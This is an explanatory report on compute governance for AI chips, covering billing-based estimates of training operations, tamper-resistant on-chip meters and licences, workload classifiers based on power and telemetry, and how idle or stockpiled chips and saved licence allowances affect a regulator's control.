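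Slowing the clock could still help an owner whose chips generate text. Memory speed limits the example chip to 5 × 10^13 operations a second, or 5% utilization, and a GPU's memory runs on a separate clock from its arithmetic units. If the owner halved the clock speed of the arithmetic units, the units would still keep up with the memory. The chip would produce text at about the same rate, but the licence would last 13.6 days instead of 6.8, so the owner would get about twice as much text from it. A rule could prevent this by setting a minimum clock speed or adding an expiry date.

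New generations of chips change the amount of work possible in a cycle more than adjustments to the clock do, because designers get most of their gains by adding arithmetic units and making them more capable. A successor to the example chip might also run at 1.7 GHz but have 2.5 times the peak rate. A licence for 10^15 cycles would still last 6.8 days, but would now permit up to 1.5 × 10^21 operations. Counting chip-hours has the same weakness. An owner who replaced all 10,000 chips with the new model could do 2.5 times the work while reporting the same number of chip-hours.

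Weighting the hours by performance corrects for this. The regulator chooses a reference chip and multiplies each chip's hours by the ratio of its peak rate to the reference chip's, in the same number format. If an owner runs 10,000 of the older chips and 4,000 of the new ones for 100 hours, the plain total is 1.4 million chip-hours. With the older chip as the reference, the weighted total is 2 million, half from each group. At 100% utilization, the whole fleet would perform 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which equals 2 million hours at the older chip's peak rate.

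A weighted total therefore includes everything in the formula for operations except utilization. It doesn't show how well a cluster is run or whether it has switched to a shorter number format. The weights are also less accurate for text generation. If the new chip's memory were only 1.6 times as fast as the old one's, it would produce about 1.6 times as much text per hour, but each of its hours would still count as 2.5.

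A regulator could adjust licences in the same way, by giving the new chip 4 × 10^14 cycles instead of 10^15. Each licence would then allow the same maximum amount of arithmetic on either chip, but the new chip's licence would need renewing every 2.7 days. The adjustment makes sense if the aim is to limit how much computing an owner does. It is unnecessary if the aim is to make all the chips stop within a week of a refused renewal, because the original licence already does that for both.

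### From rented hours to operations

Rented hours are practical to count because compute providers already record them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates billing records as usable now. It cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that another four years would then pass before enough of the new chips were in use. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware licence would take about three months to reach a proof of concept and six to reach a more robust version, though it would be more vulnerable to physical attack than one built into the hardware.

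The theoretical estimate of Heim and colleagues applies the formula for operations to billing records. For chips of a single type:

**operations ≈ billed chip-hours × 3,600 × peak rate × assumed utilization**

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. The provider knows the number of chip-hours from its invoices and the peak rate from the manufacturer, but has to assume the utilization and the number format.

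The example of 60,000 H100s for 90 days from Heim and colleagues, which comes to about 130 million chip-hours, shows how much the assumptions matter. With a round peak rate of 10^15 and their utilization of 34%, about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, or all 60,000 could do it in 57. The number of chips needed changes with each assumption:

| Peak rate (operations per second) | Utilization | Chips needed for 10^26 operations in 90 days |
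|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 20% | 64,000 |
| 10^15 | 34% | 38,000 |
| 10^15 | 60% | 21,000 |
| 2 × 10^15 (8-bit numbers) | 34% | 19,000 |
| 10^15 | 100% | 13,000 |
| 2 × 10^15 (8-bit numbers) | 100% | 6,400 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of ten, even though the chip is the same and the billing records are equally accurate. If a provider reported only customers who rented at least 60,000 chips for 90 days, it would miss one who rented 40,000 for the same period and passed 10^26 operations at 34% utilization.

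Heim and colleagues consider the theoretical estimate useful mainly as an upper limit on what a customer could have computed. To get an upper limit, the provider has to assume 100% utilization and the fastest number format the customer could have used. If the provider instead assumes average utilization of 34%, a customer who achieved 45% would exceed the estimate by about a third.

That ceiling is far above what most customers achieve, but a provider can use it to rule out large training runs. A customer who rented 1,000 of these chips for 90 days could not have performed more than 1.6 × 10^25 operations, even with 8-bit numbers. The provider can be sure, without looking at the customer's code, that no training run of 10^26 operations took place on those chips.

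Billed hours can also exceed hours of work. Suppose a customer reserves 1,000 chips for 30 days and uses them for ten. The invoice covers 720,000 chip-hours, which at 40% utilization would mean about 1.0 × 10^24 operations, three times the true figure. If the rule concerns a single training run, the total may also include chips that could not have worked on it together. Heim and colleagues suggest checking the layout of the provider's network, since machines that can't communicate can't share a parallel job.

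Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed a way to use chip-hours despite these uncertainties. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes their proposal, the provider would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The provider would still have to convert the threshold from operations into chip-hours. On the example chip, with 16-bit numbers, 10^26 operations take 28 million chip-hours at 100% utilization and 69 million at 40%. If the provider set a warning at 28 million, the cluster of 10,000 chips running at 40% utilization would trigger it after 116 days, having performed only 4 × 10^25 operations. If the provider set the warning at 69 million instead, a customer running the same chips at 60% utilization would have performed 1.5 × 10^26 operations by the time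 they triggered it.

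## Making the count trustworthy

A customer would struggle to falsify billing records because another company keeps them. When an AI company owns its chips, nobody else keeps such records, and a regulator has to rely on either the company's own figures or a count made by the chips. AI chips already count much of what they do, but their owners can change the results.

### Why existing counters are not enough

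A performance counter is a small store on the chip that records how many times a particular event happens, such as a floating-point instruction or a memory access. Programmers use these counters to find out why a program runs slowly. They set a counter to zero, run the program and read the result, so the counter has to be easy to reset. A regulator needs counters that are hard to reset, but O'Gara and colleagues note that users can control and reset today's counters directly. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) add in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the host computer can also forge or suppress the readings, and that the H100 has no sealed log to preserve the true ones.

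A counter that nobody could reset would not be enough, because its readings leave the chip through software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the chip's operator controls this software and could send the regulator invented numbers or old readings from an authorised job.

The risk depends on who is using the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguish a cloud customer, who controls only the programs on a rented machine, from an owner, who controls all the software on a machine. A compute provider can therefore put some trust in the existing counters on machines it rents out, but a regulator can't rely on the same counters in an AI company's own data centre.

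### The parts of a trustworthy meter

O'Gara and colleagues call a protected counter a "secure meter". The user cannot control its value, which resets only on permitted occasions, such as when a licence is renewed.

The total also has to survive a loss of power, which erases a chip's fast working memory. Flash memory keeps its contents, but it is slow to write and wears out with repeated writing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the running total in fast memory and copying it to flash at intervals, perhaps once an hour, or about 44,000 writes in five years. If the power failed between copies, a small charge stored in a capacitor would power one last save.

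A chip without the capacitor could instead add a fixed amount to its total at every restart, to cover whatever it did after the last save. This is much less accurate for operations than for cycles. Suppose the example chip is training at 40% utilization and loses power 50 minutes after an hourly save. It has performed 1.2 × 10^18 operations since that save. To be sure of covering them, the meter has to add an hour's work at the peak rate, or 3.6 × 10^18 operations, which is three times too many. A cycle meter would add an hour's cycles for 50 minutes of running, which is only 20% too many.

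A meter that counts down an allowance is easier to make trustworthy than one that keeps a running total. In both of Petrie's licence designs, the chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off, so the owner has no reason to cut the power on purpose. With a running total, an owner close to a limit would benefit if a power cut erased the count.

The chip still needs a way to reject licences it has already used. In one version of Petrie's later design, the chip permanently changes one bit of memory for each licence, and 2,000 bits are enough for daily licences over five years. Since nobody can change the bits back, the count can't fall. O'Gara and colleagues consider this method practical only for rare events, which rules it out for counting operations. Petrie's main version avoids permanent memory by having the chip generate a new random number for each request. Each licence is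 valid only for the number in its request, so an old one doesn't work.

A rule that refers to dates needs a real-time clock. O'Gara and colleagues describe one as a protected counter that advances at a steady rate and constantly corrects itself for temperature and pressure. A clock that lost two seconds a day would be about an hour slow after five years, which hardly matters for a licence that lasts a week. Deliberate interference is a greater concern, since someone could slow the clock by changing the chip's surroundings or power supply.

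The clock also has to keep running while the chip is off, including during shipping and storage, so O'Gara and colleagues would put a battery inside the chip's protective enclosure. Alternatively, the chip could get the date from outside each time it starts. It would send a random number to a trusted time server, which would return the date and the number in a signed message. The random number stops an owner from holding back the clock by supplying an old message. If the data centre had no internet connection, someone would need to carry the messages in and out.

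All these values need memory that the owner can't alter. O'Gara and colleagues would let only one designated component of the chip read and write it. They consider the memory that ordinary chips use for permanent settings nearly adequate, but a meter would rewrite it more often and need stricter security. One option is standard flash memory in a sealed enclosure with a filtered power supply.

Finally, the chip has to report its total in a form that the owner can't change. It can digitally sign the total with a private key that it generates and keeps, while the regulator holds the matching public key. A fresh random number in each request for a reading would prevent the owner from resubmitting an old one.

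The signature shows which chip a reading came from, but not that the reading is right. If someone corrupts the number on its way to the signing component, the chip signs the wrong number. The H100 already has some of the necessary features. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the manufacturer builds secret keys into each chip, and the chip can prove that it is running approved firmware. But the H100 lacks a protected path from the counters to the signing component.

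One way to provide that path is a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that shields programs and data from the machine's owner. Monfared and colleagues are sceptical because researchers have repeatedly broken into such environments on ordinary processors, and NVIDIA says its version is not meant to resist advanced physical attacks. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a secure meter and a small signing component might be enough. This design would leave less to attack and avoid slowing the chip's main work.

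### What operations and time each require

Operations are harder to count than cycles because there are so many of them and they happen all over the chip. A 64-bit counter, a common size, can hold values up to about 1.8 × 10^19. If it counted single operations at the example chip's peak rate of 10^15 per second, it would fill up in about 5.1 hours and start again from zero. An operation meter therefore has to count in larger units. With units of about a million operations, the same counter would last about 600 years.

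| | Operations | Clock cycles | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the meter has to follow | Arithmetic units across the chip | One clock signal | Time, even when the chip is off |
| Most it can add per cycle | About 590,000 | 1 | Not applicable |
| Time to fill a 64-bit counter, counting one at a time | 5.1 hours at the peak rate | About 340 years at 1.7 GHz | No practical limit, counting seconds |
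| What it needs when the power is off | Memory that keeps the total | Memory that keeps the total | A battery, or a trusted date at restart |

Unlike a cycle meter, an operation meter also depends on the manufacturer's figures for how many operations each type of instruction performs. A single matrix instruction can perform thousands, and the figures may change with every new design.

Calendar time is the easiest quantity to define, but it is the only one the chip must keep measuring while switched off. Counting cycles would probably be the simplest choice for a regulator who wants a dependable meter soon, provided the rule doesn't depend on how much work each cycle did.

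### Energy, memory and network traffic

A regulator could also look for signs of use other than arithmetic and time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes its list of the H100's counters from a 2024 analysis by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND. The list includes operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, traffic over NVLink, which connects GPUs to each other, and traffic over PCIe, which connects a GPU to the rest of its server. If the chip had some extra circuitry, a licence could set a maximum for any of these six quantities.

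Power is an attractive measure because an inspector can check it from outside, and data centres already meter their electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But power isn't proportional to the number of operations. A chip uses some power when it is idle, and more when it moves data to and from memory, even if it does few calculations with that data. It can also perform more operations with the same energy if it uses shorter number formats.

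The clock speed also changes the energy needed for each operation. The power a circuit uses to switch is roughly proportional to its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage. If an owner slows the clock by 20% and this allows a 10% lower voltage, switching power falls by about 35%, while the chip does at most 20% less work.

The next table shows how far an estimate based on power alone could be off. The power figures are illustrative, and the estimates assume that the chip is always training with 16-bit numbers.

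| Activity | Power | Actual operations per second | Estimate from power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 100 watts | 0 | 0.6 × 10^14 |
| Generating text at 5% utilization | 400 watts | 0.5 × 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^14 |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 700 watts | 4 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 700 watts | 8 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^14 |

Memory traffic is more useful combined with an operation count than alone, because the ratio of operations to bytes read helps distinguish text generation from training. When the example chip generates text for 17 conversations at once, it performs about 17 operations for each byte it reads, which is usually far fewer than in training.

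Network traffic can indicate whether 10,000 chips worked together on one large job or did thousands of small ones, which a separate count on each chip can't show. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, unlike chips serving separate customers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using secure meters to check that the traffic between chips stays within an agreed limit. However, heavy traffic doesn't prove that chips are training a model, because a model too large for one chip also needs several to generate text.

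### Recognising the type of work

Two studies from 2026 tested whether signals like these can identify what a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine built-in readings once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. They made 1,404 recordings on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. A statistical classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Collecting the readings doesn't slow the chip or reveal the model or its data.

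None of the nine readings is an operation count. One is called "GPU utilization", but in NVIDIA's software this means the share of time in which the chip was running any program, not its achieved rate divided by its peak rate. The classifier could help a regulator count the hours a chip spends on training, instead of all its hours of use, but it could not help count operations.

The classifier mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. If the same rate applied to the example cluster of 10,000 chips while all of them were generating text, about 300 would appear to be training. The regulator could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more real training. Accuracy also often fell below 50% when Rahman and Tajdari developed the classifier on consumer GPUs and tested it on data-centre ones, though it stayed above 90% when they developed it on one data-centre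 GPU and tested it on another.

The readings pass through software, so these results apply to a chip's owner only if the hardware prevents the owner from altering the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the software by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks, and their classifier distinguished training, text generation and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power drops briefly at the end of each step, when memory speed limits the update of the model's parameters.

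The probe can't serve as an energy meter, because it detects changes in the current but not a steady flow. To use it, the regulator would also need equipment in the data centre and probably staff to watch over it. Both studies found that an operator can make training harder to recognise, though this usually slows the training.

Neither study covered a large cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU. Under a September 2026 proposal, publicly funded computing centres would publish their chips' readings with a description of what the chips were doing. One candidate is Alps, a Swiss system with more than 10,000 NVIDIA chips, where researchers train an openly published model. Researchers could use these records to test classifiers at a realistic scale, and later add measurements from power probes and network monitors.

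According to the proposal, volunteers are unlikely to be the operators a regulator worries about, and they could still falsify their readings. An AI company might also present its participation as a substitute for real verification. But the scheme doesn't need to catch anyone to provide research data, and public projects have less reason than companies to keep their work secret.

### Timing a chip's answers

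Monfared and colleagues tried a method that doesn't rely on the chip's counters. A regulator's computer sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and records how long the GPU took. A GPU that is busy with something else should answer more slowly. They tested four kinds of puzzle on an H100 and a T4, which is an older, smaller data-centre GPU.

The first puzzle, run on the T4, has the chip try random inputs to a scrambling function until one gives a result below a target. The time this takes depends on luck, so a single time is not very informative. The times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the regulator would need about 100 answers to estimate the average to within roughly 10%. The second puzzle is a long chain of squarings that the chip has to calculate in order. Its times on the T4 were much more consistent.

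The third puzzle uses the matrix units that do most of an AI model's arithmetic. The H100 multiplied two grids of 32,768 × 32,768 numbers, which takes about 7 × 10^13 operations. The regulator can check the answer without repeating the multiplication. It multiplies a random column of numbers by the answer and, separately, by the two original grids in turn, and the two results should match. Each check takes about 6 × 10^9 operations, so five checks take about 2,000 times fewer operations than the puzzle. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five.

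All three puzzles took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays. But the puzzles measure the capacity left over from other work, so they would have to keep the chip fully occupied to leave no room for undeclared work. In ten-minute trials, a continuous stream of puzzles increased power consumption and noticeably slowed the language models.

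The fourth test checks what is in the GPU's memory. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, they asked for a result that the GPU could calculate only by reading that data. When they moved the data to the server's main memory, the result took over 350 milliseconds longer. A language model with 72 billion parameters caused a similar delay because it didn't fit in the GPU's memory alongside the data.

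This test used almost no extra power and barely slowed models small enough to share the GPU. Its main drawback is that it takes up 60 gigabytes of memory, three-quarters of the capacity of a standard 80-gigabyte H100. That would be unacceptable on a chip doing paid work but might suit one that its owner claims to have taken out of service. A regulator could check, without trusting the chip's counters, that it wasn't running a large model.

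Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds for failing the tests, or measure how often an honest owner's chip would fail or a dishonest owner's would pass. They also say the tests don't prove that a chip ran a particular program correctly. Timing evidence like this could prompt an inspection, but it can't yet be used to calculate a total to compare with a legal limit.

### Checking one meter against another

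Any single meter might fail or be tampered with, but a false reading is harder to sustain if it must agree with several others. Suppose a chip reports 10^15 cycles and 2.9 × 10^19 operations. That corresponds to 6.8 days of text generation at 5% utilization, which should use about 65 kilowatt-hours under the illustrative power figures. If the electricity meter shows 114 kilowatt-hours, the amount for 6.8 days of training, the regulator has reason to ask for an explanation.

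The comparison works only if the readings are independent. An owner who controls the software that reports operations, cycles and power could make all three agree, so at least one reading should come from equipment the owner doesn't control. The regulator also has to allow for differences that don't come from cheating, such as a chip that uses more power than others of the same model.

### Readiness and cost

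*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to build a meter into a chip. Adapting the existing counters is the cheapest. A separate processor in a sealed enclosure would be easier to protect, but a single successful attack on it could defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The third option, Petrie's thousands of small security blocks, has no single point of failure but leaves the blocks exposed across the chip's surface. The paper favours adapted counters for domestic rules that compute providers cooperate with, and enclosed processors for international agreements.

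Petrie's blocks would take up little space, as each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly to check the signatures on licences. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or less than 0.5%. The engineering would be the greater difficulty, because chip designers would have to fit the blocks among the existing circuits, and a faulty block could stop an honest owner's chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this design as a form of operation metering, but each block counts only the small tasks it controls. The 0.5% therefore covers only an off-switch with an allowance, and a meter that reports total FLOP would need more circuits.

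Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, a report on the enclosed-processor design, suggest as rough guesses that AI companies might tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% ordinarily and about 5% if regulations required it. The enclosure's cost would depend on the purpose of the rule. Verifying what a chip has done only requires an enclosure that lets an inspector see signs of tampering afterwards. Guaranteeing that a chip will obey limits in future also requires the enclosure to disable the chip before an attacker can get past the meter.

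New hardware would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, that period would end between late 2030 and late 2034. The estimate cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is five and a half to eight years in all, which would mean mid-2032 to the end of 2034.

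Petrie and Aarne wanted their system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. By their estimate of one to four years, built-in hardware could have met that date only if manufacturers had started soon after the report appeared in April 2025 and finished near the fast end of that range. They therefore also consider adding equipment to existing chips, for example by replacing the card that connects a server to the network with one that monitors the data passing through it. This would be faster and depend less on the chip's manufacturer, but the monitoring equipment would be easier to separate from the chip.

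## Idle chips, stockpiled chips and saved allowances

Even a perfect meter on every chip would not measure how much more computing the owner could do by using the chips more heavily. Companies often own chips that they hardly use or haven't yet installed. Under a licensing scheme, they may also have unused allowances, which they could use to keep computing after the regulator had decided to stop them.

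### Four ways for a chip to be idle

A chip might be crated in a warehouse, powered off in a data centre, switched on and waiting for work, or reserved by a customer who uses it very little. The table shows what each measure records over 30 days for a single chip in each of these states, and for a rented chip that trains all month. The clock runs at 1.7 GHz when the chip is computing and at a fifth of that speed when the chip is on but idle. The lightly used chip computes for three of the 30 days, at 40% utilization.

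| State of the chip | Operations | Calendar time | Powered-on time | Allocated hours | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a warehouse | 0 | 30 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Installed but switched off | 0 | 30 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switched on without work | Almost 0 | 30 days | 30 days | 0 | 0.9 × 10^15 |
| Reserved but lightly used | 1.0 × 10^20 | 30 days | 30 days | 720 | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| Training all month | 1.0 × 10^21 | 30 days | 30 days | 720 | 4.4 × 10^15 |

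The top two rows are identical because neither chip is in use, so no measure of use can distinguish them. Yet an owner could start the installed chip within minutes, while the warehoused chip might need months of building work first.

A different contract would change the allocated hours. If a customer had reserved the chip that was switched off, the invoice would show 720 hours even though the chip did no work. If an AI company trained on its own chip all month, there would be no invoice and no allocated hours.

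### How many chips are waiting

Singh (2026), in the trade press article *What are dark GPUs*, defines dark GPUs as chips that a company has bought but can't switch on or can't fully use because of a lack of electricity, an unfinished building or a poorly designed system. The term therefore covers several rows of the table.

The best-documented recent case is Amazon's. In October 2026 Business Insider reported on internal emails from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*, AWS expected to receive about $5 billion worth of NVIDIA's GB300 server racks, followed by another $3 billion a month, and was holding some of the equipment in warehouses because some sites lacked the power to run it. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) adds that the first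 delivery was due in August and that at least one AWS team saw no clear way to move its racks into data centres. In its defence, Amazon said that keeping finished hardware close to where it will be installed is good practice. IBTimes UK points out that the emails don't establish that all the incoming racks are idle.

As a rough estimate, $5 billion would buy 1,250 GB300 racks at an assumed price of $4 million each. With 72 GPUs per rack, that is 90,000 GPUs. If each had 2.5 times the peak rate of the chip in the running example, together they could perform 10^26 operations in about 13 days at 40% utilization. But each rack can need up to 142 kilowatts, so all of them could need nearly 180 megawatts. Some of the chips were in warehouses because there wasn't enough power.

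Some wait before chips are put to use is normal. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag of several months between NVIDIA's sale of a chip and its availability to an AI company. If a buyer received $3 billion of racks a month and each rack waited four months, $12 billion of equipment would be waiting at any time, even with no shortage of electricity.

Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, has estimated that $200 billion to $300 billion worth of chips across the industry could be in storage or without power, Infobae reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts spending on AI chips at tens of billions of dollars a quarter. At less than $100 billion a quarter, even Zitron's lower figure would equal more than six months of purchases. That is possible if power shortages have lengthened the usual lag between buying chips and running them, but it is one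 person's estimate, and some of the total would be ordinary delay.

Construction delays also suggest that some chips sit idle, though they don't prove it. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate expects delays or cancellations for 30% to 50% of the AI data centres due to open in the United States in 2026. At least 16 gigawatts of capacity was due that year, but only about 5 gigawatts was under construction. A buyer whose data centre is late may postpone the chip order or send the chips elsewhere.

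There is less public evidence about chips that are installed but underused. The utilization range of 20% to 60% from Erben and colleagues describes training runs, so it leaves out the hours when a chip has no run to work on. Chipmakers may also be unable to tell accurately how much capacity is being built or left idle. That is one possible reason they haven't raised the alarm about construction delays, a silence that Asa Fitch of the Wall Street Journal wonders about in a column summarised in The Week's *Data centers*.

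### Why zero use doesn't mean zero capability

Suppose the owner of the example cluster has another 10,000 identical chips in storage. The meters on the stored chips read zero, and those on the working chips show that the cluster is on course to reach 10^26 operations in 289 days. If the owner had run all 20,000 chips from the start, reaching that total would have taken about 145 days.

The difference matters most to a regulator who relies on early warning. If the regulator set an alert at 5 × 10^25 operations, the original cluster would trigger it after about 145 days, apparently leaving another 145 days to respond. If the owner then switched on the stored chips, only 72 days would remain, even though every reading up to the alert had been correct.

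The unused part of what an owner's chips could do is their latent capacity. For a given period:

**latent capacity = operations the owner's chips could perform − operations they did perform**

The first term depends on an assumed utilization. At 40%, the 20,000 chips could perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations in a year. If half of them stayed in storage, the meters would record 1.3 × 10^26 operations, and the latent capacity would be the other 1.3 × 10^26.

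Busy chips can have unused capacity too. A cluster that generates text at 5% utilization could perform eight times as many operations by switching to training at 40%. The owner wouldn't have to buy, move or install anything, so this capacity may be available sooner than chips in a warehouse.

Stored chips are only useful once they have power, cooling and network connections. Ten thousand GPUs would fill 139 GB300 racks and could draw about 20 megawatts. An owner with that much spare power at a finished site could start using them far sooner than one still waiting for a grid connection. A regulator could therefore classify stored chips by how soon the owner could run them, instead of treating them all as ready or all as harmless.

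Epoch AI found that the AI chips sold so far were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, based on their peak rates with 8-bit numbers. Just one per cent of that, or 150,000 H100s, would reach 10^26 operations in about 19 days if the chips worked as one cluster and performed like those in the running example.

### The need for an inventory

To calculate latent capacity, a regulator needs an inventory that lists each chip's model, owner and location, and whether the chip has power. A rule that concerns only past use also needs an inventory, because a company that owns 12,000 chips could report accurate readings from only 10,000 of them, which could make the total too low.

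Public estimates suit research on the whole market, but an inspector can't use them to check whether a particular crate still contains its chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, which may not yet be running in a data centre. Epoch AI estimates how many NVIDIA chips the largest cloud companies own from analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending, and its figures for China don't explicitly model smuggled chips. In separate work on component supply, it also adjusts for chips that NVIDIA and AMD have made but not yet recorded as sold.

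An official inventory could start with the manufacturer, before the first sale. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping a registry of the public keys that identify individual chips, so that anyone checking a chip's signed report can compare it with an ownership record. Large owners presumably already keep much of the necessary information. Amazon, for example, says it has systems for tracking the equipment it holds near its sites.

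Licensing also gives the regulator a partial inventory of chips, because owners have to identify their chips to obtain licences. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, suggests that if a random inspection found chips missing, the regulator could stop issuing licences for them. But a chip would not appear in the inventory if its owner had never applied for a licence for it.

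Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample. If 100 of 10,000 stored chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Meters could show whether the remaining chips had been used. An inspector could power up a few, record their lifetime totals of clock cycles, and repeat the readings at the next visit. If a total had risen by more than the inspection itself would explain, someone had used the chip between visits.

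### When unspent allowance carries over

With on-chip licences, a stored chip can be used immediately only if its owner has a valid licence for it. The regulator's control over idle and stockpiled chips then depends on how much unused allowance their owners can save.

Suppose each chip in the example cluster receives enough allowance to train continuously at 40% utilization, and six months' worth goes unspent because a building opens late. Each chip has 6.3 × 10^21 operations in hand, or 6.3 × 10^25 for the cluster. The regulator then stops issuing licences. What the owner can still do depends on whether the allowance is in operations or in clock cycles:

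| Utilization after licences stop | Allowance in operations | Allowance in clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Lasts 6 months, 6.3 × 10^25 operations | Lasts 6 months, 6.3 × 10^25 operations |
| 80% | Lasts 3 months, 6.3 × 10^25 operations | Lasts 6 months, 1.3 × 10^26 operations |
| 5% (generating text) | Lasts 4 years, 6.3 × 10^25 operations | Lasts 6 months, 0.8 × 10^25 operations |

Doubling utilization from 40% to 80% halves the life of an allowance measured in operations. An allowance measured in cycles lasts just as long, but the cluster does twice the work, enough in this case to take it past 10^26 operations. Few training runs could reach 80%, but switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers at 40% would have the same effect.

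The text-generating cluster shows the opposite problem. Its saved operations are too few for a training run of 10^26 operations, but they would let the owner keep serving customers for four years after the regulator tried to stop the chips.

Carry-over matters less for a limit on one training run, because the run's total is the same whenever the work takes place, but it weakens a limit on an owner's annual computation. An owner who saved half of one year's allowance of 1.3 × 10^26 operations could perform 1.9 × 10^26 the next year, by running the original chips at 60% utilization or by bringing stored chips into use.

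In the firmware design, where each licence covers 10^15 cycles, six months of allowance at full clock speed amounts to 27 licences per chip. An owner who switches off a chip loses only the licence in use. Petrie calls saving up licences "licence stockpiling" and recognises that it would let owners keep their chips running for longer if the regulator stopped approving licences.

Smaller licences don't solve the problem on their own. Fifty-four licences of half the size would last just as long as the original 27.

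### Proof of use and expiry dates

Petrie's remedy is for the regulator to issue more licences only after the owner proves that earlier ones have been used. The chip would sign a report giving the number of the last licence it had activated, and the regulator would compare that with the number of the last one issued. If the regulator allowed one unused licence per chip, a running chip could have at most the licence in progress and one spare. It would stop within 13.6 days of the regulator issuing the last licence, provided its clock ran at full speed.

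A chip can provide proof of use without tracking the date. The proof shows that the chip has activated a licence, but not that it has done useful work, because restarting the chip discards the remaining cycles and starts the next licence. Restarting wouldn't help an owner build up a reserve, because they would lose permission to run the discarded cycles.

A stored chip could still keep its one spare licence for years. At 40% utilization that licence covers 2.4 × 10^20 operations, so 10,000 stored chips would hold 2.4 × 10^24 operations in reserve, far below 10^26. An owner would need about 425,000 stored chips to reach 10^26 on spare licences alone. The remedy therefore works well against modest stockpiles but less well against very large ones.

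O'Gara and colleagues propose expiry dates instead. A chip with a real-time clock could reject a licence after a certain date, which would stop an owner from saving up licences and using them all at once. Expiry suits permissions that are difficult to withdraw. Chapin and Lehr make the same case for radio equipment in *Time-Limited Leases For Innovative Radios*. If a right to transmit lapses by itself, nobody has to find or contact everyone who holds it, which may cost too much.

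The regulator has to decide whether the date limits only when a licence can be activated or also when the chip can be used. If it limits only activation, a chip could activate a licence on the last day and keep running until it had used up the allowance. That would take 6.8 days for an allowance of 10^15 cycles at full clock speed, but 54 days for an allowance of 2.4 × 10^20 operations on a chip generating text at 5% utilization. To guarantee that chips stop by a certain date, the licence has to forbid both activation and use after that date.

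A third approach is to require a new licence each time a chip starts up. In Petrie's later design, the random number that ties each licence to one request would also prevent owners from preparing licences for chips that are switched off, because the number for the next start-up doesn't exist yet. A chip that stayed on could still accumulate allowance, because the design adds each new licence to the balance and sets no maximum. The regulator would have to limit how many licences it issued to a running chip.

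The next table compares these rules for licences of 10^15 cycles at full clock speed.

| Rule | Longest a running chip can continue after the last licence is issued | What a chip stored for a year can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction, 27 licences saved | About 184 days | Run for about 184 days |
| Proof of use, with one spare licence allowed | 13.6 days | Run for 6.8 days |
| No use more than 14 days after issue | 14 days | Nothing |
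| New request at every start-up, one licence at a time | 6.8 days | Nothing |

The stricter rules leave honest owners less time to deal with a broken connection to the regulator. Petrie suggests making licences valid for long enough, perhaps several days, for owners to restore contact another way, such as by satellite link or a storage device carried to the site. But if the regulator refuses to renew an owner's licences, that owner gets the same extra days. A regulator who wants chips to stop within a week can't also promise owners that their chips will keep working through a two-week outage.

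### The costs of expiry

When unused allowance expires, owners lose it even if they had an innocent reason for not using it. If a chip has a 30-day allowance and spends ten days under repair, the owner may lose a third of it. If a power fault stops the whole example cluster for a month, about 10^25 operations of allowance would lapse, a tenth of a 10^26 training run. An owner who could raise utilization from 40% to 50% would catch up in four months if the allowance carried over, but couldn't catch up if it expired and each month's allowance was sized for 40%.

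Construction delays could waste even more of an allowance. If the allowance for a new rack began on delivery and the rack then waited four months for electricity, four months of the allowance would expire unused. Starting the allowance at installation would avoid this, but the regulator would need to know when the rack was installed, which is another reason to keep an inventory.

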